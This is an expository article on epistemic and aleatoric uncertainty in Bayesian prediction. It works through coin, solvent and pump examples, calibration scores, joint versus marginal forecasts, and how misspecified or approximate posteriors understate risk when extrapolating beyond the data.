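# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in Bayesian prediction, and why posterior averages can understate risk away from the data

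## The two kinds of uncertainty and how a Bayesian model makes predictions

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers commonly divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even if someone knew the model's parameters. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which parameters or which model are right, and suitable data could reduce it. Suppose a gambler knows that one coin is fair and that another lands on the same side 99% of the time, but not which side. The sensible forecast for the next toss of either coin is 50% heads. More tosses of the fair coin wouldn't improve that forecast, but a single toss of the biased coin would almost certainly reveal which side it favors.

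"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate epistemic uncertainty by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili is as unsure of the answer as of a coin flip, but could look it up in a dictionary. The distinction became popular in deep learning largely through Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, who described epistemic uncertainty as the kind "which can be explained away given enough data". Whether it can be depends on how much data there is and which data it is, as discussed below.

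### From prior to forecast

A Bayesian model begins with a set of hypotheses about how outcomes arise, each of them a setting of the parameters $\theta$. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the probability of each setting before any data come in. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the observed data $D$ if that setting were the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one, which gives the posterior, the probabilities of the settings after seeing the data:

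$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

For the lopsided coin there are only two hypotheses, heads-heavy and tails-heavy, and each has a prior probability of 0.5. If the first toss comes up heads, its likelihood is 0.99 under heads-heavy and 0.01 under tails-heavy, so the posterior probability is 0.99 for heads-heavy and 0.01 for tails-heavy.

To forecast a new outcome $y$ at an input $x$, the model takes the forecast of every parameter setting and averages them, with the posterior as the weights. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

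$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

This operation is called posterior averaging, or Bayesian model averaging. Before any toss of the lopsided coin, it gives a probability of heads of ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.5. After one head, it gives 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802. An alternative that takes less computation is to forecast using only the MAP estimate, the single setting with the highest posterior density. After one head this makes little difference, since the MAP forecast is 0.99 and the average is about 0.98. Before the first toss, however, the MAP forecast would be far too confident, because the two hypotheses tie and the gambler would have to forecast either 99% or 1% instead of 50%.

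As data accumulate, the posterior usually narrows, which is called posterior contraction. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) illustrates this with a coin whose true chance of heads is 0.35 and a broad prior centred on one half. The prior's standard deviation is about 0.22. If 3,500 of 10,000 tosses come up heads, the posterior's is about 0.005. The forecaster then knows the chance of heads almost exactly but still cannot tell how the next toss will land. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, and more tosses would not remove it.

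### Splitting the uncertainty into two parts

The averaged forecast no longer separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that epistemic uncertainty has been "averaged out", so a forecast of 50% looks the same whichever coin it came from. Recovering the two parts requires going back to the forecasts made under each parameter setting and measuring how far they disagree. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) sets out the two standard ways of doing this.

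One uses the law of total variance, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and both outer operations run over the posterior:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big(\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}(y\mid x,\theta)\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the average spread of outcomes within each hypothesis. The epistemic term is the spread of the hypotheses' mean predictions. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, both coins have a total variance of 0.25. For the fair coin, all of it is aleatoric. For the lopsided coin, each hypothesis has a variance of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the remaining 0.2401 comes from the distance between the two means, 0.99 and 0.01.

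The other decomposition uses entropy, $H=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. The split is

$$\underbrace{H\big(y\mid x,D\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H\big(y\mid x,\theta\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I\big(y;\theta\mid x,D\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, which measures how much we would learn about the parameters, on average, by observing the outcome. It equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and it is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

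Both coins have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, because both forecasts are 50%. There is only one hypothesis about the fair coin, and the entropy under it is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. For the lopsided coin, the entropy under either hypothesis is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits. The other 0.92 bits are epistemic. The third row is for a coin about which the gambler knows nothing, so that every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the forecast is again 50%.

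| Coin | Forecast of heads | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Lopsided (99%), side unknown | 50% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Every bias equally likely | 50% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

In the last row, the wholly unknown coin has less than a third of the lopsided coin's mutual information, even though the gambler knows less about it. This is because mutual information grows with disagreement between hypotheses, and many of the unknown coin's possible biases lie close together in the middle of the range. Hüllermeier (2022), in the lecture *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, therefore calls mutual information a measure of conflict more than of ignorance. Researchers disagree about whether the two terms in general measure what their names suggest.

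After the lopsided coin shows one head, its total entropy drops to 0.14 bits, of which 0.08 are aleatoric, as before, and 0.06 are epistemic. The coins also differ in the chance that two tosses land the same way, which is 50% for the fair coin and 98% for the lopsided one. This chance can't be worked out from the forecast for the next toss alone.

Many papers use natural logarithms and so report entropy in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. Kirsch's lecture *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* gives a three-class example in which two predictions have practically the same total uncertainty, 1.10 nats, the maximum for three classes. But the epistemic part is 0.016 nats in one prediction and 1.084 nats in the other.

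*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) derives the choice between variance and entropy from the loss the forecaster wants to minimize. Variance is the expected loss of the best single-number guess under squared error, and entropy is the expected loss of the best probability forecast under logarithmic loss.

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is most clearly useful when deciding what data to collect. Depeweg and colleagues trained a network on 750 points in three clusters, with few points between them and noise that varied in size across the input range. Epistemic uncertainty was high in the sparse regions, where new data would help most. Total uncertainty did not single out these regions because noise raised it elsewhere.

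### What counts as irreducible

For most practical purposes, whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the modeller's choice of inputs and hypotheses, although Kendall and Gal's definition makes the distinction sound like a fact of nature. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes of points that overlap when a model uses a single feature of each point. No amount of data will tell the classes apart in the overlap. Adding another feature separates them cleanly, so what was noise can now be learned. Learning it takes more data, however, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls.

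Hüllermeier's lecture gives a sequence of numbers that look random, beginning 116, 304, 194, 341 and ending in 156. Each number is the remainder when the previous one is multiplied by 237 and divided by 971, so the next is 74. Uncertainty about the next number is aleatoric for a model that treats the numbers as random draws, but epistemic for one that includes such rules among its hypotheses. The same is true in principle of the coin toss, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, since full knowledge of the coin's physical state would improve on a 50% forecast. But Haußmann and colleagues note that in standard quantum mechanics radioactive decay is random as a matter of physical law, so no richer model can remove that uncertainty.

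A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses is the true one. If someone fits a straight line to a curve, for example, the error remains no matter how much data is collected. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a disagreement about how to classify this error. Some researchers count it as aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, while others refuse to because a better class of models could. Neither decomposition above has a term for this error, because both take the hypotheses as given and measure only the disagreement among them.

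Whether uncertainty is "reducible" also depends on which data one can get. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, builds an example with two types of input. All the training data are at type 0, where outcomes are fair coin flips. At type 1, outcomes are flips of a coin that lands on one side 99% of the time, and the flips at type 0 carry no information about which side. The mutual information at type 1 therefore stays at 0.92 bits whether there are ten training examples or ten million, although one observation at type 1 would remove most of it. This uncertainty is epistemic, but more data of the usual sort cannot reduce it. A model that has to predict away from its data is often in this position, because its predictions there depend on parameters that the training data never constrained.

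### Computing the posterior in practice

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. Such a network may have millions of weights, so nobody can compute the integral that averages its predictions over all possible settings exactly. Practitioners instead draw a limited number of weight settings from an approximation to the posterior, run each on the input and average the forecasts. They can also use these draws to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. In regression, for example, the spread of the predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the average of the predicted noise variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Approximation methods differ in how they obtain the draws.

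Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle moving over the posterior as if it were a landscape, with a correction step that keeps the visited points in the right proportions. Given enough time, it samples from the true posterior, and Depeweg and colleagues call it the gold standard, but every step needs several passes over the full dataset. Variational inference needs much less computation. It searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. The mean-field version treats all weights as independent, usually with a bell curve for each, so it cannot represent weights that vary together. The Laplace approximation fits a single bell-shaped distribution around the MAP estimate, wide in directions where the posterior falls off slowly and narrow where it falls off fast, and ignores any other peaks.

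Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. In Monte Carlo dropout, Kendall and Gal keep it on at prediction time and run the same input through the network many times. They use the variation between runs to approximate variation across the posterior.

A deep ensemble averages the forecasts of several networks that start from different random weights and train separately. Whether this is Bayesian is disputed. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) describes ensembles as not truly Bayesian, because the members settle wherever their training happens to end, but accepts them as a rough approximation to posterior averaging. Young is more critical, arguing that when the training objective has one best predictor, well-trained members all converge on it. For the lopsided coin, every member would forecast 50%, so their disagreement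 would vanish while the 0.92 bits of uncertainty remained. Young notes that members do become samples from a posterior if their starting weights come from the prior and the training procedure anchors them to it, but in practice training seldom does this.

### Shift, calibration and scores

Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. Covariate shift is the special case in which the inputs change but the relation of outcome to input stays the same. For example, a system trained to spot pedestrians in daytime photographs undergoes covariate shift when used at night, because the pictures look different but what counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed. Swapping one coin for another halfway through a series of tosses, by contrast, changes the relation itself, and a posterior based on the earlier tosses won't reflect the change unless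 the model allowed for swaps. Covariate shift can be harmless, as when a hospital sees more elderly patients than before but the training data included plenty of them. It becomes a problem in an extrapolation region, where training data are absent or very sparse, either beyond the data or in a gap between them. Haußmann and colleagues caution that whether an uncertainty estimate rises under shift depends on the method, since most methods are calibrated only for data like the training data.

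Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, suppose a model makes 200 yes-or-no predictions. It assigns a probability of 90% to its answer in 100 of them, and 80 of those answers are right. It assigns 60% to its answer in the other 100, and 60 are right. The model is overconfident at 90% and calibrated at 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. In this example, the ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. The result can change with the choice of bins.

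Two other scores compare each forecast with what happened. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0, and lower is better. Some papers sum it over all classes, which doubles the figure when there are two. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome, and higher is better. On the 100 overconfident predictions above, the Brier score is 0.17 and the log-likelihood is −0.54. If the model had assigned 80%, they would have been 0.16 and −0.50. Both are proper scores, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. The log-likelihood penalizes confident errors far more heavily, and it is minus infinity if the model assigned zero probability to even one outcome that occurred.

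A forecast can be well calibrated even when the forecaster knows very little. Suppose a bag holds many lopsided coins, half biased towards heads and half towards tails. A forecast of 50% for the first toss of each coin is perfectly calibrated, and Young shows that a model that always gives this forecast passes every calibration check. Its log-likelihood is −0.69 per toss, compared with −0.06 for someone who knows which way each coin leans, but the lower score reveals the missing information only when there is a better-informed forecast to compare it with.

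Averages over a test set can also hide a failure in an extrapolation region. Suppose 990 of 1,000 test cases resemble the training data and the model is perfectly calibrated on them. On the remaining ten, it is 99% confident but right only half the time. Those ten cases raise the expected calibration error (ECE) by only 0.0049.

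## What averaging over hypotheses keeps and what it hides

Posterior averaging has advantages over forecasting from a single parameter setting, even at inputs far from the training data. Suppose a factory plans to use a new solvent and its analysts have two hypotheses. Under the first, which has 5% of the posterior weight, each exposure harms the worker with probability 0.9. Under the second, which has 95%, the solvent is harmless. The posterior average probability of harm from one exposure is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.045, or 4.5%.

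### What speaks for the average

Averaging can't make a forecast more certain than the hypotheses are on average. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, which means that mixing forecasts either raises it or leaves it unchanged:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\big)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\,H\big(p(y\mid x,\theta)\big)$$

The entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts is the mutual information. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the individual forecasts from their mean. KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another and is never negative, so the gap is never negative either. For the solvent, the average forecast has an entropy of 0.26 bits, while the two separate forecasts have an average entropy of 0.02 bits.

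A similar argument applies to the log-likelihood score. If an exposure causes no harm, the average forecast scores ln 0.955, or −0.05, whereas the two hypotheses' separate scores average −0.12. If the exposure causes harm, the average forecast scores −3.10, whereas the hypotheses' scores average minus infinity because one hypothesis assigned harm zero probability.

Neither result compares the average with the truth. If every hypothesis assigns high probability to the same wrong outcome, the average does too. The average can also have lower entropy than some of the hypotheses in it. Here, its entropy is lower than the harmful hypothesis's 0.47 bits.

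A posterior average is also calibrated, in one sense, at any input, however far from the data. This holds if the true parameters are a random draw from the prior, as in *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021). If we generated many worlds this way and kept only those that produced the dataset $D$, their true parameters would follow the posterior, by Bayes' rule. The share of these worlds in which harm occurs at input $x$ would therefore be the posterior average at $x$. The same is true for every other dataset and input, so among all cases with a forecast of 4.5%, harm occurs in 4.5%. The distance between $x$ and the data doesn't matter, provided that whoever picks $x$ knows no more about the true parameters than the data reveal.

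However, 4.5% is a frequency across worlds, and no single world has that rate of harm. The solvent is harmless in 95% of worlds and harms nine in ten workers in the rest. The guarantee also depends on the prior and does not hold under misspecification.

For someone who wants to minimize the expected loss of a single decision, the average forecast is enough. If $L(a,y)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, then

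$$\int p(\theta\mid D)\sum_y L(a,y)\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\,d\theta=\sum_y L(a,y)\,p(y\mid x,D)$$

The left side averages the expected loss under each hypothesis, while the right side uses only the averaged forecast. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, gives essentially this derivation, using the example of an even-money bet that the tenth roll of a possibly loaded die will be a two. The bettor may have many hypotheses about the loading, but only the average probability of a two affects the expected winnings.

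Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, stresses that the right probability to use is the mean of the possible probabilities, not the median that some had suggested. For the solvent, the median is zero, but the mean is 4.5%. If harm costs $1,000, the expected loss without a mask is $45, so a $30 mask that prevents the harm is worth buying. A forecaster who used the median or the MAP estimate would not buy it.

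An approximate average can also be good enough. Wen and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, choosing by an approximate forecast lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the expected KL divergence, in nats, between the exact posterior forecast and the approximation. For example, a divergence of 0.005 nats lowers expected reward by at most 0.1.

These results apply when the loss depends only on the outcome being forecast and the decision-maker can't learn more before choosing. They also assume that expected loss is the right standard. People who would rather act on the most cautious plausible hypothesis dispute this.

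### One hundred exposures

Now suppose the factory plans to expose 100 workers once each. Someone who knows only the 4.5% figure might treat these as 100 independent risks. The chance of at least one harm would then be 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the chance of 50 or more would be almost zero. Under the analysts' two hypotheses, both chances are about 5%, because the solvent would harm either nobody or about 90 of the workers.

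| | 100 independent risks of 4.5% | 5% chance that every risk is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harms | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 | 19.6 |
| Chance of at least one harm | 99% | 5% |
| Chance of 50 or more | about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 5% |
| Risk of the next exposure after one harm | 4.5% | 90% |

Treating the exposures as independent makes some harm seem almost certain, when it is unlikely. It also makes a disaster seem impossible, although its chance is one in twenty. The 4.5% forecast is correct for each exposure taken alone, but combining the forecasts this way is wrong because all the exposures depend on the same unknown property of the solvent.

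The law of total variance shows how quickly the error grows. Let $\phi$ be the unknown chance of harm per exposure and $N$ the number of harms in $n$ exposures. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(N)=\underbrace{n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(1-\phi)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{n^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

For 100 exposures to the solvent, the aleatoric term is 0.45 and the epistemic term is about 385, because chance variation between workers largely evens out over many exposures but uncertainty about a parameter they share does not.

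Engineers meet the same problem in systems with backups. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warned that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, and that analysts may overlook this if they misclassify the uncertainty. For example, a system might have five pumps of the same design, any one of which can do the job. All five share the same failure probability, which is equally likely to be 1% or 8%, so the average is again 4.5%. Treating the failures as independent at that average gives a chance of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ that all five fail. The mixture gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, nearly nine times as much, even though these two hypotheses are far closer together than the two about the solvent.

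Whether assuming independence overstates or understates a risk depends on the event. The chance that all $n$ pumps fail, $\phi^n$, curves upward as $\phi$ rises, so putting the average $\phi$ into the formula gives too low an answer. The chance that at least one fails, $1-(1-\phi)^n$, curves downward, so using the average gives too high an answer. Both results follow from Jensen's inequality, as does the entropy result above.

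Nuclear risk analysts call this dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation, because their estimates for identical components rest on the same data. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes an appendix on the correlation and an example of the error from leaving it out. Deng (2018) notes that when analysts sample a risk model's parameters but ignore the correlation, they often get about the same answer as when they use average parameters. Agreement between the two calculations is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Howard works through a case where, if one nuclear plant fails, analysts must assign a substantially higher probability that a second plant in the same group will fail.

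### Marginal and joint forecasts

A forecast for one outcome is called a marginal predictive distribution. A joint predictive distribution covers several outcomes at once, including any dependence between them. A Bayesian model can produce it by multiplying the forecasts within each hypothesis first and averaging afterwards:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_n,D)=\int\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\Big)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

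The chance that two exposures to the solvent both do harm is 0.05 × 0.9², or 4.05%. Multiplying the two marginal forecasts gives only 0.2%. The posterior therefore contains the information about dependence, which is lost when only the marginal forecasts are passed on.

Pearl (2013) argues in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* that a bet on a single event doesn't show how sure the bettor is of the probability. That confidence can be judged by how far the forecast would move if the bettor learned more about the causes of the event. In one of Pearl's examples, 49% of a faulty machine's coins have two heads, 49% have two tails and the rest are fair. The forecast for a new coin is 50% heads. If its first two tosses give a head and a tail, the coin must be fair. The forecast is still 50%, but there is now good reason to be confident in it.

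By this test, the solvent forecast deserves little confidence. One harmful exposure moves it from 4.5% to 90%, and one harmless exposure moves it to 0.5%. An analyst who had kept only the 4.5% figure could make neither revision. Wen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for forecasters who update as data arrive without storing the old data. Such forecasters must retain nearly all the information the data held about the joint distribution of future outcomes to stay close to the exact posterior forecast for each single outcome.

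Joint forecasts also matter for one-off choices if the payoff depends on several outcomes. Wen and colleagues imagine a service that recommends two films to a user who is equally likely to have either of two tastes. One film will almost certainly please a user with the first taste and displease a user with the second. Another does the reverse, so each has a 50% chance of pleasing this user. Two milder films each have a 62% chance. A service that ranks films by their marginal forecasts picks the milder pair, and the user dislikes both about 13% of the time. Recommending the first two films instead makes it almost certain that the user will enjoy one.

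A forecaster needs more of the joint distribution for some questions than for others. Howard shows that the chance of $r$ events in $n$ similar trials depends on the first $n$ moments of the unknown probability $\phi$, which are the averages of $\phi, \phi^2, \dots, \phi^n$. A marginal forecast gives only the first moment.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, found a way to learn the second moment from data. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, such as two people's labels for one image. The model predicts one answer, and then predicts the other after seeing the first. If it already knows the true probabilities, seeing the first answer doesn't help. Any improvement therefore measures what it didn't know, and for an answer $y$ the epistemic variance is

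$$p(y)\,\big(p(y\mid y)-p(y)\big)$$

where $p(y\mid y)$ is the forecast of $y$ after the model has already seen $y$ once. For the solvent this is 0.045 × (0.90 − 0.045), or 0.038, which is exactly the variance between the two hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on pairs. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to larger groups of answers and higher moments. But calibration on pairs has to come from pairs, and someone has to collect them at inputs like the ones the model will face. In an extrapolation region there are few or none.

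### How well common methods forecast jointly

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) generated random two-class problems from small neural networks, so they knew the true probabilities. They trained seven methods on 1 to 1,000 points and measured the KL divergence between each method's forecasts and the truth, both for single outcomes and for ten outcomes jointly. The table gives results for six of the methods, and a lower divergence is better.

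| Method | One outcome | Ten outcomes jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods predicted single outcomes almost equally well. When predicting ten outcomes jointly, the deep ensemble, dropout and variational inference did about as well as a single network, which treats the outcomes as independent. Langevin sampling, a relative of HMC, did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation. Adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member, which keeps the members' predictions from being too similar where data are scarce, achieved most of the same gain. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that an "epinet", a small network attached to an ordinary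 one, also improves joint forecasts, with less computation.

Osband and colleagues also tested how well the methods, apart from Langevin sampling, made decisions. Each method chose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown payoffs. After 50,000 choices, methods with better joint forecasts had lost less reward relative to always taking the best action. The quality of single-outcome forecasts was not significantly correlated with these losses. An example from Wen and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose one action is equally likely to always pay or never pay, and every other action is known to pay half the time. The single-outcome forecast is 50% for every action, but only the first action is worth trying as an experiment.

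Results on the testbed show that joint log-likelihoods can add useful information to marginal ones, though the testbed's problems are small and artificial. Wen and colleagues cite a study of regression models by Wang, Sun and Grosse, who concluded that joint log-likelihoods add little in practice. The testbed's test inputs come from the same distribution as its training inputs, so its results show that popular approximations can lose shared uncertainty even without dataset shift.

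### Four causes of understated risk

The solvent analysts considered a hypothesis in which the solvent was harmful, gave it a sensible weight and computed the average exactly. Models in use may fail to do any of these, and even when they do all three, reporting only a single number can mislead. Each of these four problems can make a forecast away from the data understate risk, and each has a different remedy.

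Measures of disagreement can be low despite a real risk if the hypotheses all extrapolate alike. If every hypothesis that fits the data predicts no harm at a new input, the average predicted harm is zero, and so is every measure of disagreement. Suppose a model contains only straight lines relating dose to harm. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows to almost a single line, and the model forecasts confidently at ten times the highest dose tested, even if harm rises steeply beyond some threshold. Johnson and colleagues produced this kind of false confidence within the range of the data. They trained a deep ensemble and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model with a prior directly over functions) on many samples from a pattern that neither could fit everywhere. Both were wrong in one region, although their estimated uncertainty there was low. A wider set of hypotheses can fix this problem,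 but more data of the same sort doesn't.

Lossy approximation is a different problem, in which the computation drops uncertainty that the exact posterior contains. A Laplace approximation around the harmless hypothesis could miss the harmful one. Random sampling can also miss it by chance. Someone who draws ten parameter settings from the exact posterior has a 60% chance of missing a hypothesis with 5% of the weight, and if they miss it, they would estimate the solvent's risk as zero. With 100 draws, the chance of missing it falls to 0.6%. Better approximations or more computation can fix this problem.

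The training data may also never have constrained the parameters that matter at the new input, as in Young's example with two types of input, so the forecast there depends on the prior. If the analysts had initially given the harmful hypothesis a probability of 0.5% and collected no data that bear on it, the forecast would be 0.45%, and nothing in the data would show that it was too low. A forecast also doesn't become more trustworthy just because no further evidence is coming. Pearl's example is a patient who has a 10% chance of stomach cancer and refuses to answer any of the doctor's questions. The refusal means that the 10% won't change, but it gives the doctor no more reason to be confident in it. Only relevant data or a better-founded prior would justify more confidence.

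Even an exact average over well-chosen hypotheses can hide disagreement. *JUCAL* (2026) compares several doctors who each say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis with several who give contradictory diagnoses. Averaging can produce the same forecast in both cases. That forecast is enough for a single bet on the diagnosis, but someone deciding whether to order another test, or how to treat a hundred patients with the same unexplained illness, also needs to know how much the doctors disagree.

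## Proofs about prediction outside the range of the data

A forecast far from the data depends on what each hypothesis predicts there, where no observation has tested it. An analyst can work out this forecast by hand for simple models, and researchers have proved what happens to it for some neural networks as the distance from the data grows without limit.

### A straight line fitted to a parabola

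Suppose the truth is $y=x^2$ plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst observes 1,000 points, with $x$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, and fits a Bayesian straight line $y=a+bx$ with broad priors on the intercept, the slope and the size of the noise. The model is misspecified because the true relationship is curved. The line with the smallest average squared error over this range has a slope of $\mathrm{Cov}(x,x^2)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$, which is (1/12)/(1/12) = 1, and an intercept of 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. With 1,000 points, the posterior is concentrated near this line, $y=x-\tfrac16$.

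At $x=3$ this line predicts 2.83, while the truth is 9. The variance of the forecast has the usual two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,D)\approx\underbrace{s^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{s^2\left(\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\right)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $s^2$ is the inferred noise variance, and $\bar x = 0.5$ is the average input. The inferred variance is 0.01 + 1/180 = 0.0156. It is larger than the true variance of 0.01 because the average squared gap between the parabola and the line is 1/180, and the model can represent that gap only as noise. The aleatoric standard deviation is therefore 0.125. At $x=3$ the bracket equals 0.076, so parameter uncertainty has a standard deviation of only 0.034. The combined predictive standard deviation is about 0.13, but the forecast is wrong by 6.17, nearly 48 times as much.

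More data from the same range shrink the epistemic part and leave the error where it was.

| Points between 0 and 1 | Parameter uncertainty at x = 3 | Predictive standard deviation at x = 3 | Error, in predictive standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.129 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.125 | 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 49 |

Checking overall coverage on fresh data between 0 and 1 would not reveal the problem, because about 5% of outcomes there fall outside the model's 95% intervals, as they should. But at either end of the range, where the parabola lies 0.17 above the line, about 22% fall outside. A plot of the errors against $x$ would show a clear curve.

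Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in the position paper *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, make the general argument that systematic error in the predicted mean inflates the aleatoric estimate and is missing from the epistemic one. This can happen even with flexible models. In their example, a deep ensemble learns a function that wiggles rapidly on the left of its range, where there is almost no noise. The networks could represent the function, but regularization (the pressure towards simple solutions during training) keeps them from fitting it. They all miss the wiggles in much the same way, so the ensemble estimates high noise and low epistemic uncertainty there, even though the noise is low and the model is wrong.

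A reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), proves that if a model's epistemic uncertainty is calibrated, that uncertainty cannot also reflect the model's bias. It still concludes that users can trust such a model locally. But checking this calibration requires observed outcomes, and the analyst has none near $x=3$.

### Why the posterior settles on one wrong line

The narrowing in the table follows from what Bayes' rule optimizes. An equivalent way to define the posterior is as the distribution $q$ over parameter settings that minimizes

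$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\Big[-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\Big]+\frac1n\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The first term is the average logarithmic loss of the individual settings, each scored alone. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, and it fades as $n$ grows. Once it has faded, putting all the weight on the setting with the lowest loss minimizes the first term. If the model contains the truth, that setting is the truth. Otherwise it is the setting whose forecasts have the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which some statisticians call the pseudo-truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that the posterior concentrates there under certain conditions. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves related results without the usual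 smoothness assumptions, for models whose log-likelihood is a concave function of the parameters.

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, explains why this is a poor way to predict. What matters for prediction is the loss of the averaged forecast, which, as noted above, is never higher than the average loss of the individual settings:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[-\ln \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,p(y\mid\theta)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[-\ln p(y\mid\theta)\big]$$

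With enough data, the Bayesian posterior minimizes the right-hand side. It also minimizes the left-hand side only if no mixture of settings predicts better than the best single setting. When the model is misspecified, a mixture often predicts better.

A posterior average can predict much worse than another weighting of the same hypotheses. Suppose half of all measurements cluster around −3 and half around 3, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1, and the model allows only a single bell curve of that width with an unknown center. The posterior concentrates on a center of 0. The resulting 95% prediction interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96 and contains about 15% of the measurements, and the average log loss is 5.9 nats. Giving equal weight to the centers −3 and 3 would reproduce the true distribution and reduce the loss to 2.1 nats. The model includes both centers, but Bayes' rule gives them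 almost no weight because each fits half the data very badly.

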